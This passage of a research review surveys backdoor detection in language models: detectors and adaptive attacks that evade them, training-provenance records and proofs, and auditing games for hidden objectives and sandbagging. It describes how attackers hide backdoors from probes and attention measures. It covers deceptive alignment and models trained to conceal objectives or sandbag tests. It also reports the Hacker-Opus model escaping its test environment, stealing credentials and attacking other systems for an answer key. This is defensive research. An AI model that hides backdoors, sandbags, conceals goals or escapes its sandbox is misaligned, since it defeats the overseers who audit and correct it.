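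Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoors into the language models. The defender had all the weights and a small set of trusted prompts, but no information about the trigger. Functional attribution almost perfectly detected the backdoor triggered by a software engineer's biography, while two detectors that read internal activity had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.45, about the same as guessing. On image classifiers with 5% poisoned data, the best of seven other defenses scored 0.83, compared with 0.93 for functional attribution on the same scale.

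The defender clearly won these contests, but no attacker had trained a backdoor against functional attribution. An attacker who did would presumably try to make the backdoor depend on the same weights as ordinary answers. Keenan and colleagues argue that this would damage ordinary accuracy, but they checked the premise only in a toy model and acknowledge that real backdoors don't separate so cleanly.

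### An attacker who imitates the public model

Haselhorst and colleagues did test their method against an attacker who knew it. Their defender trains a public model to imitate the suspect model's activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models' activity still differs.

An auditor doesn't know the trigger, so they can't test it directly. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore ranked 518 topics by how much the two models differed on ten prompts for each. An AI model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, though the researchers had specified a few topics close to the triggers. For the backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter, the topic "Harry Potter" ranked first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly help auditors by comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the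 original.

The adaptive attacker, who didn't know the defender's prompts, trained the backdoored model to keep its activity close to the public model's. The score in the table is the number of standard deviations by which the Harry Potter topic stood out. A score above 1.645 puts a topic in roughly the top 5%.

| Pressure to hide | Backdoor fires when it should | Backdoor fires when it shouldn't | Score | Rank among 518 topics |
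|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Low | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Medium | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| High | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

In a narrower version of the attack, the topic stayed among the top 16, while the backdoor fired at most 44% of the time.

Hiding clearly made the backdoor less effective, but the low-pressure attacker might accept that. The score was just below the threshold, and the backdoor still fired about half the time. If the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of three would succeed is about 86%. The loss would matter much more to an attacker with only one chance. A user may also notice if the backdoor fires on the wrong prompts.

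The test may understate the defense in two ways. First, the scores are for a topic near the trigger, not for triggering prompts, on which the two models could still differ sharply. Second, the 3.24 in the table probably comes from the less sensitive of the researchers' two versions of the score. In their main experiment, the two versions gave this topic 3.27 and 6.06.

However, an attacker can avoid the topic ranking without weakening the backdoor by choosing an arbitrary password as the trigger, because a password has no related topics for an auditor to find. The two models still differed when a prompt contained the password, so the method could work as a run-time alarm even where it fails as an audit. Haselhorst and colleagues call their adaptive test preliminary. It covered one backdoor, and the score didn't fall steadily as the pressure increased. None of their suspect models had more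 than 9 billion weights.

### Masking one word at a time

Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with an answer of all blanks, predicts every blank at once, and fills them in over several steps. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to look for triggers. Its defense, UNMASK, examines the model's predictions rather than its hidden layers, but it also looks for something a backdoor seems to need.

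UNMASK blanks out each token of the prompt in turn and measures two things. The token's influence is the change in the model's first predictions for the answer, averaged over the five positions that change most. Its independence is

m / (m + c),

where c is the probability the model gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. A token is suspicious if influence times independence is high.

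For example, suppose someone asks for a bread recipe in a prompt that also contains the unrelated computer command "sudo". If m is 0.001 and c is 0.0001 for "sudo", its independence is 0.91. For "flour", m might also be 0.001, but c might be 0.2 because the other words suggest it. Its independence would then be 0.005, even though "flour" may well influence the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models, built with two attacks that some of the researchers had helped develop. The attacker controlled the training. The defender had the model and some ordinary prompts, but didn't know the trigger or its effect. At a false-positive rate of 5%, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggering prompts, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven defenses adapted from other kinds of model. UNMASK took less than a second per prompt.

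The strongest adaptive attacker trained the backdoor to have little influence on the first predictions. This worked, but it also cut the trigger's success rate from 82% to 6% at the weakest pressure for which Wang and colleagues report a rate, and to 2% at the strongest. They tested this on one model with one trigger, and an attacker might find a better compromise with less pressure.

Attackers who changed the trigger itself had mixed results. Choosing a common word didn't help, even one that appeared in 23% of ordinary coding instructions. Phrases were sometimes harder to catch, because blanking out one word leaves the others in place. UNMASK caught every triggering prompt for eight of 12 backdoors with phrase triggers, but only 61% for one with a three-word trigger. All of these backdoors still fired at least 93% of the time, so using a phrase sometimes made detection harder with little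 loss of reliability.

### Hidden from probes, visible in attention

*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model ignore any text between two secret markers. If the markers surround the sentence that names a patient's cancer, the model answers that the document doesn't specify the cancer. In October 2026, Russinovich reported that hiding this backdoor from probes made it more visible in the model's attention, the operation that carries information from one token to another.

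In the simpler versions of the backdoor, the model's answers left out the marked text, but a probe could still read it from the internal activity 57 to 79% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Russinovich then trained a stronger version that kept the content from reaching the rest of the model. Across six models with 4 to 120 billion weights, probes were right 2.2 to 4.5% of the time.

But the stronger version had unusual attention. Russinovich measured how much later tokens attended to the marked passage, divided by how much they attended to an equally long passage just before it. This ratio averaged between 0.76 and 1.97 in the unmodified models, but was between 0.0002 and 0.43 in the backdoored ones. The attempt to hide the content caused this anomaly. When Russinovich removed the part of the training that limited attention to the passage, the ratio in one model returned to normal,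 and probes could recover all the hidden content again.

Russinovich also tried three adaptive attacks on Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. The backdoor works only if the model does not use the marked text.

| Version of the model | Probe accuracy | Attention ratio | How often the model used the marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | About 100% | 1.97 | 100% |
| Stronger backdoor | 2.7% | 0.42 | 0% |
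| Trained against a probe | 30% | 0.03 to 0.08 | Over 90%, on a different test |
| Trained to imitate normal attention, by a rough measure | 99.8% | 7.31 | 100% |
| Trained to imitate normal attention, by the detector's measure | 100% | 1.20 | 97% |

None of the adaptive attackers evaded both detectors while keeping a working backdoor. The last attacker came closer on a second small model. Its attention ratio was 1.04, compared with 1.59 for the unmodified model, and it failed to use the marked text 29% of the time. But probes could still read the text almost perfectly.

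The attention measure doesn't catch every backdoor. One of the simpler backdoors had a normal-looking ratio of 1.01, and only the probes exposed it. The defender also has to know or guess the markers. When Russinovich gave the detector 192 candidate pairs, the true pair ranked first for every suspect model, but a search without such a list never found it. A defender who knows the markers can more easily test a model by putting a few facts between the markers and asking about those facts. The unmodified models answered all eight such questions, and a backdoored one answered none.

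### Seeing a backdoor and switching it off

If a direction in a model's activity shows that a backdoor is about to fire, a defender might try to stop it by pushing the activity the other way. This technique, called steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to the activity while the model runs. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried it on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights.

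They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, whose publishers have removed the tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts more than 9,000 of them. Comparing the weights of any such model with the original's would always show changes, and a backdoor could be among them.

Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the six questions Anthropic had used for its probes, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. Multiple-choice tests could also miss the damage steering did to a model's written answers.

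Probes could still work as detectors despite this result, because a direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without causing the backdoor's behavior. Directions also may not have fixed meanings. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single steering direction that produced four different behaviors when applied at four different strengths.

Removal is much easier once the defender has the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained each model to ignore the triggers that UNMASK had located. With 512 ordinary prompts, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from 95% to 1% and hardly changed the quality of other answers. Finding the trigger is often the difficult part. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) reports tests on a range of backdoors, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques detected that a model had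 been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

### Does hiding always cost the attacker something?

Attackers defeated older detectors for image classifiers by removing a gap between representations that their backdoors didn't need. A language model's backdoor, however, has to recognize its trigger and change the answer. If a detector measured something that every backdoor needs to work, even an attacker who knew about the detector would have to accept either a weaker backdoor or a higher risk of being caught. This would give defenders a lasting advantage.

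The adaptive tests fit this argument, but they are weak evidence for it. The people who designed the defenses also designed the attackers, and they tested them on one or two models each. In most cases, they trained a model toward two goals at once, but it met only one. Although that particular training method failed, some set of weights might still meet both goals. Larger models may also have more room to hide a backdoor.

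A single backdoor could refute the argument if it fired reliably, left ordinary answers intact and evaded several different detectors at once. The defender would have to name those detectors in advance, because otherwise the defender could claim after every successful evasion that the backdoor must be visible somewhere else. Russinovich names some criteria in advance by listing three results that no attack has yet achieved together: making the model ignore marked text in general, evading probes and keeping attention normal. If an attack did achieve all three, the next detector would be a probe on the marked passage itself.

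No published result proves that hiding always involves a trade-off. Russinovich says the trade-off may not be fundamental. A model could in principle attend normally to a passage and still not use its content.

Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on UNMASK's signal, but proving the trade-off would require a lower limit. In their own example, an answer consists of two words, each either "yes" or "no". The words agree 99% of the time without the trigger and disagree 99% of the time with it. In both cases, each word by itself is "yes" half the time. The model's first predictions are therefore the same with and without the trigger, and the signal is zero, even though the answers are almost always different.

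A simple calculation rules this out for some backdoors. Suppose a trigger makes the model write a fixed command of seven tokens 99% of the time. Each token must have a probability of at least 99% at its position. If these probabilities were the same without the trigger, the model would still write the command at least 93% of the time, and the backdoor would no longer be secret. So the trigger has to change at least one of the probabilities. But UNMASK detects the change only if the model's first predictions match what it finally writes, and an attacker who controls the training might be able to prevent this match.

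A difference that must exist may still be impossible to find. The cryptographic constructions described earlier contain working backdoors that no efficient defender can recognize, if their hardness assumptions hold. The argument that attackers must give something up to evade detection can therefore apply at most to backdoors produced by ordinary training or editing. Even for those, it is still a hypothesis, supported by a few tests.

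## Records of how a model was trained

Proofs of undetectability assume that the defender has only the finished model. A defender who could also check where the random numbers for the first layer came from would catch even the backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues, which a defender with unlimited computing power can't reliably find in the weights. A model's provenance is the set of verifiable records of the data, code, randomness and weight changes that produced it. The proofs still hold when such records exist, but they no longer describe the defender's situation. The difficulty is making records that a dishonest trainer can't fake, at a price someone will pay.

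### What a record has to cover

Each entry channel needs its own part of the record.

| Part of the record | What it can expose | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Data: a fingerprint of every training example, in order | Examples that someone secretly added or swapped | Poisoned examples that are on the list and look harmless |
| Code and settings | A changed learning algorithm | A flaw in software that honest trainers also use |
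| Random numbers | A rigged first layer, or a data order chosen to steer the weights | Seeds that the trainer tried and rejected |
| Weight changes after training | Edits by hand, such as Lazarus | Edits made before the first recorded version |

An attacker needs a gap in only one row. For example, a trainer with perfect data records can still edit seven neurons on the last day. Linking the records to each other takes the most resources, but it is also necessary, because a list of documents and a file of weights don't prove how a model was trained unless someone can check that training on those documents produced those weights.

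### Signing the files

The last row of the table is the easiest to cover. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint completely. The publisher lists the fingerprints of all the model's files in a manifest and signs it digitally. A user checks the signature, recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the manifest. This takes little computing. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing a model with 8 billion weights, together with the extra numbers its training algorithm keeps, took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip.

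*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that does this for models of any format and size. OpenSSF (2025), the open-source security foundation behind the tool, followed in June with a common specification so that software from different vendors can check the same signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025.

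Signing protects against an attacker who alters the weights between the publisher and the user, for example with a stolen account on a download site, but not against a backdoor that was already there when the model was signed. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the files, the signature and the identity of the supposed signer, so a pass shows who signed the files and that they haven't changed since. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes this as confirming that the model is what its creators intended, but a model whose creators intended a backdoor would also pass.

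Two proposals would go further. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, treats signatures as a step toward tamper-proof records of how a model was made. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding proofs about the properties of the training data. Both depend on a link between data and weights that is still missing.

### Checkpoints as evidence

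In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed one way to make that link, called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data order and settings. A verifier picks a few intervals, usually those in which the weights changed most, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the resulting weights are close to the next checkpoint. The verifier can't require an exact match, because different graphics cards round numbers differently.

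Forgers exploited that tolerance. They could pick a supposedly random starting point close to the weights they wanted, construct examples that pushed the weights in a chosen direction, or join the start of one training run to the end of another. Another limitation is that proof-of-learning was designed to settle who owns a model, so it only had to resist forgers who use less computation than real training takes. Someone who plants a backdoor during training has already done the computation for a real run.

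Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they called proof-of-training-data. The trainer must convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced the weights, even if the trainer has plenty of computing power for a forgery. The verifier gets the data, the code and the checkpoints, and measures how well the model at checkpoint W has memorized an example d:

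M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is unusually low on an example the model has just trained on, then rises partway back as the model forgets. In a genuine transcript, memorization of each portion of the data therefore peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern, and in a glued transcript, memorization of older data drops suddenly. Testing 1% of the data is enough to see the pattern, and the new checks together take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues tested the checks on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and found the same memorization pattern in public models with up to 1 billion.

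The memorization test can't find secretly added data, because the verifier doesn't have the hidden examples to test. Retraining a suspicious interval did reveal an addition of 5% from a different source, but an interval in the GPT-2 run covered about 490 million tokens, so the addition was about 25 million tokens. By comparison, 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would total 250,000 tokens, a hundredth as much. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, whether they come from a few documents or from small edits to the weights. The method suits a regulator who wants to know whether a company trained on a large collection of forbidden material.

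### Running the training again

If a verifier could reproduce the training exactly, there would be no tolerance to exploit. A single hidden document would change the weights, and the final hash would no longer match. Exact reproduction is hard because computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics cards of different types add numbers in different orders. Over thousands of steps, these differences accumulate, and two honest trainers end up with different weights.

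Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the drift as follows:

1. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each operation, which erases most of the differences between cards.
2. Where a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer logs the choice and the auditor copies it.
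3. Both sides hash the weights at regular checkpoints and combine the hashes in a tree, so that one hash at the top stands for the whole run.
4. If the top hashes match, the audit is over. If they differ, the two sides search down the tree for the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 100,000 checkpoints, this takes about 17 comparisons.

A judge then needs to check only one short stretch of training to decide who is at fault. The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA card, both when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The GPT-2 logs took up about 20 megabytes per training step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the logged choices from each step.

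A dishonest trainer with n of these choices open could pick among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to insert a backdoor of the trainer's choosing, because all of those models come from the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to others.

Arun and colleagues instead force every card to add numbers in the same order. In their scheme, a client hires at least two trainers for the same job. If the results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and recalculates only that. With 20 saved checkpoints, the trainers have to repeat less than 6% of the run to settle a dispute.

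The fixed order made training 67% slower for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and fine-tuning 126% slower for one with 8 billion. Having two trainers do the smaller job takes about 3.3 times as much computing as an ordinary run. The client gets the right result if at least one trainer is honest, but two colluding trainers can agree on a backdoored model. The software also limits each trainer to one graphics card, whereas companies train large models on thousands.

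### Random numbers that nobody chose

An auditor who repeats the training exactly can still miss a rigged first layer. In Srivastava and colleagues' protocol, the trainer shares the random numbers with the auditor. If the attacker drew those numbers dishonestly and the auditor copies them, the auditor's run starts from the same rigged layer and ends with the same hash.

A partial answer is to derive all the random numbers from a short seed, using a standard public generator. Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the data:

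s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins the pieces, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. Changing one bit of one example gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order. The trainer therefore can't tailor the examples to the starting point. But r leaves more than 4 billion seeds to choose from, and small changes to the data give more.

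Publicly verifiable randomness also removes this choice. A randomness beacon is a service that publishes fresh random numbers at set times, which nobody should be able to predict or alter afterwards. The trainer publishes a hash of the data, code and settings, waits for the beacon's next number, and hashes the two together to get the seed. Anyone can repeat the calculation. The attacker has to commit before the random number is drawn, and the same order makes defense possible in Christiano and colleagues' game. The scheme requires trust in the beacon's operator, though a trainer can combine numbers from several beacons.

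For the backdoors in random first layers described earlier, the check takes very little computation because training never changes that layer. The defender expands the seed and compares the result with the layer in the released model, without retraining. For a layer that compresses 10,000 input values to 100, this means comparing a million numbers. If the seed comes from a beacon, Bogdanov and colleagues' attacker can no longer choose the matrix to fit a secret list, and must instead carry out a search that is infeasible under the lattice assumption.

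Trying many seeds wouldn't help this attacker. In the same example, the chance that a fresh matrix fits a list chosen in advance is far below one in 2 to the power of 8,000, so Choi and colleagues' seed would already stop this backdoor, even with 4 billion seeds to choose from. The beacon matters more when some seeds are only slightly better for the attacker than others, as when the attacker wants a favorable data order.

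Language models are harder to check, because training overwrites all the starting weights. The defender can confirm what those weights should have been, but also needs evidence that training started from them.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

Re-execution requires giving an auditor the data and weights, which many companies would refuse to do. A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a calculation followed the declared rules without revealing the private numbers in it. The trainer commits to the data and weights by publishing fingerprints of them, rewrites every operation as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime, and answers random challenges about those equations. These challenges keep the proof short. One standard technique checks a claimed sum of a million terms in 20 rounds of questions, and a trainer who lies about the sum will almost certainly give an inconsistent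 answer.

Producing these proofs is very slow. Kaizen, a system that proves the full training of an image network with 10.1 million weights, takes 882 seconds per training step, according to a figure cited in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months, even if GPT-2 were as small as that network. Another system, zkDL, needs only tens of seconds for networks of about 10 million weights, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

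Proving how larger models were trained becomes feasible if the trainer freezes the original weights and trains only a small LoRA adapter. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved every part of such training steps for models with up to 13 billion weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimated that proving each step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps at four minutes each would take 28 days to prove. When they ran the system on the largest model with long inputs, proving a step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has. Checking a proof took 14 to 31% as long as making it, so a customer can't yet do it instantly.

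*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports better figures, with 17 to 31 seconds per step and a combined proof for 10,000 steps that a laptop checks in about 0.13 seconds. Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported. In all these cases the proof covers only the fine-tuning, so a backdoor in the frozen original model remains even though the proof is valid.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove how a model was trained by proving only its test score. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Adding up timings of separate operations, they get a total of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The method prevents a company from swapping in another model for the test, but it hardly helps against backdoors, because the auditor's texts are unlikely to include the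 trigger.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | Whom the defender has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Any size | Seconds of hashing | The signer |
| Transcript tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus some retraining | The tests, which have no proof behind them |
| Re-execution with rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million, fine-tuning | Training 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, audit 1.3 to 1.7 times | One honest auditor |
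| Re-execution in a fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | 1 billion trained, 8 billion fine-tuned | 67% or 126% more time for each trainer | One honest trainer |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training (Kaizen) | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion | Two to four minutes per step | Cryptographic assumptions, and the original model |

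Trusted hardware is a faster alternative. The trainer runs the training inside a protected area of a chip, and the chip signs a statement of what it ran. But the defender has to trust the chip maker, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from a single graphics card can make the guarantee worthless for everyone.

### 250 documents in a billion

Even if all of this works and the record is complete and true, it does not stop an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages. The developer honestly downloaded, listed and trained on those pages, and every proof will confirm that. The record does give the defender a chance to look for the poison.

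Looking at everything may be too expensive, so suppose an auditor examines a random million documents out of a billion. Souly and colleagues planted a working backdoor with 250 documents. The sample misses any one of them with a probability of 0.999, so the chance that it includes at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

| Documents examined | Chance of including at least one of the 250 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 22% |
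| 2.8 million | 50% |
| 12 million | 95% |
| 18.3 million | 99% |

If the attack needed 0.1% of the data instead of a near-constant number of documents, the first sample would contain about 1,000 poisoned ones.

An auditor whose sample includes a poisoned document must still recognize it. If the auditor recognizes one only half the time, the 22% falls to about 12%. It could fall much further, since the experiments on poisoned training data showed that such data can pass a screen for harmful content. An auditor who sees one odd page among a million also has little reason to suspect an attack.

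The trainer should also publish a single hash of the whole list before a randomness beacon picks the million documents. Otherwise, the trainer could fill the sample with clean documents. With a hash tree, about 30 hashes are enough to prove that a given document was on the list of a billion. These proofs take roughly a kilobyte per document, or a gigabyte for the whole sample.

The data record is more useful once a developer has a suspicious phrase to look for, either from an incident or from a scanner that reconstructs triggers. The developer can then search all billion documents for the phrase in one pass, which may turn up the planted documents and where they came from. This works even years later, because the attacker can't alter the record. Exact re-execution also prevents a dishonest trainer from leaving the 250 planted documents out of the record.

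### Who keeps the record

The person who plants the backdoor may also control the records. If an insider of the kind Zeng and colleagues warn about can also use the company's signing key, they can give the edited model a valid signature. A company can make this harder by keeping the signing key from anyone who can edit the model, and by publishing each checkpoint's hash as soon as training produces it. The insider would then have to explain why the released weights don't match the last public hash.

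Large language models pose two further problems. Choi and colleagues' protocol requires the trainer to fix the data before training, so it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data during training. Developers also build on models from elsewhere, and even a perfect record of their own work doesn't show how those models were trained.

Most published weights have no record that links them to their training data. Many have been fine-tuned, compressed and merged by different people, and Zeng and colleagues advise download sites to show a model's provenance before anyone can download it. It may be too late to create such a record for older models. If the trainer didn't save the data order, the seeds and the checkpoints, nobody can repeat the run exactly, and a signature added now would show only that the files haven't changed since they were signed.

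## Audits of models with hidden objectives

Even a complete and accurate training record can't rule out dangerous hidden behavior, because training could produce it without any attacker. A model might learn to behave well until it believes training is over, and then pursue another goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats it as a special kind of backdoor. To test whether auditors could detect such a model, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The flaw is often a hidden objective, a goal that the model pursues but doesn't reveal when asked.

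### Training in the attacker's role

In ARC's analogy, a reliably well-behaved model corresponds to the original model, a deceptively aligned one to the backdoored model, and a clue that training is over to the trigger. The training process takes the place of the attacker. ARC draws four conclusions:

1. In the worst case, no efficient method can tell from a finished model whether it is deceptively aligned.
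2. In practice, a defender may be able to detect the deception when something triggers it, or change the model so that it is no longer deceptive. The defender would use regularization, which pushes a model toward more normal behavior, and success would depend on the kind of regularization.
3. In the worst case, no efficient method can detect the deception at run time either.
4. Information about the training process might make efficient run-time detection possible even in the worst case.

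The two negative conclusions come from the cryptographic constructions described earlier. ARC concedes that ordinary training is unlikely to produce constructions that precise. But people can't understand the inner workings of most trained networks, so ARC still treats obfuscation as a potential problem.

The second conclusion comes from the relearn-and-vote defense, which works only if the original and backdoored models rarely disagree. ARC considers this assumption realistic, because training would correct a model that often misbehaved on training examples. But the defense also needs a random trigger, and a deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. It might look for real customer data or notice that a prompt lacks the stilted phrasing of a test. A copy trained from scratch could also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

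In another respect, deception that arises from training is easier to detect than a human attacker's backdoor, because the attacker can read papers about detectors and design around them. When a developer first applies a detector to a trained model, nothing has shaped the model to evade it. The developer can lose this advantage by using the detector to decide which models to keep. Suppose 100 training runs produce 10 deceptive models and the detector catches 8 of them. Discarding those 8 leaves 2 deceptive models among 92, so the risk falls from 10% to about 2%. But the detector misses both of the remaining deceptive models, so running it again won't help.

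If the developer instead keeps training the 8 models until the detector stops flagging them, some may become honest while others only become harder to detect. Training then acts like an adaptive attacker. Adversarial training had a similar effect in *Sleeper Agents*, where it taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose misbehavior emerged from training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a large Claude model in 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader.

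Hacker-Opus therefore resembles a backdoored model whose trigger is the chance to satisfy a grader, although nobody chose that trigger. But its behavior is almost the reverse of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well for the grader and badly elsewhere. The researchers also found no evidence that it sought rewards beyond its current task, which suggests it wasn't waiting for a later opportunity.

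### Four teams and one model

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a language model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training, and a bias might be a preference for some irrelevant feature of an answer.

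*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only black-box access failed. This suggests that access matters, but a single auditing game is weak evidence. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the only team to fail was the black-box team.

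People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can repeat it with no memory of earlier attempts. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity, but it tended to stick to its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

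Searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity were both key to winning the game. One agent suspected from this activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. The agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model, because the researchers developed and tested them on the same game.

### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviors

A single model can't show which auditing methods work in general. For AuditBench, published in February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. These included flattering users, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a country. Some behaviors showed up in many answers and others only in particular contexts.

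The researchers made four versions of each model. They taught the behavior to two versions with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and to the other two with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all four not to confess by showing them evasive answers to imitate, and also showed one version in each pair confessions to avoid.

An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

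| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

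The helper was another AI model that wrote many different prompts for the tool. Without this helper, the investigator often used the tools badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue raw text, it never did. Steering models toward honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the investigator then pursued these false leads.

The three best tools need only black-box access. They work partly because a model may reproduce what it learned in training, as the poisoned models did in tests of Microsoft's scanner. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared the model's answers to people from different companies and found the behavior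 in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method.

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had seen only examples of evasive answers to imitate. It fell to 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had seen both evasive answers to imitate and confessions to avoid. On the latter models, which were the hardest, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and white-box tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.8 points.

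But training a model not to confess protected it better against some tools than others. When a model had learned from documents, having it continue raw text with a helper worked more than 80% of the time after either kind of training against confession.

AuditBench measures whether an investigator that knows a model has a hidden behavior can identify it. All 56 models have one, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a clean model.

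### Opponents who prepare for the audit

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include three clean models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for instance so that a dangerous model appears safe. The red team (the attackers) supplied the clean models along with two it had trained to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. It could give any of the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

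The auditors, a team of three or four people, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes on the models' internal activity. They also had a weaker reference model they knew was harmless. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models, and got two right, compared with an average of two and a half from coin flips.

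The red team made the sandbagging models harder to detect by training them to imitate a real weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Some of the harmless models' behaviors also triggered the probes.

Removing the sandbagging was much easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wanted to know what the models could do would not have needed to identify the sandbaggers.

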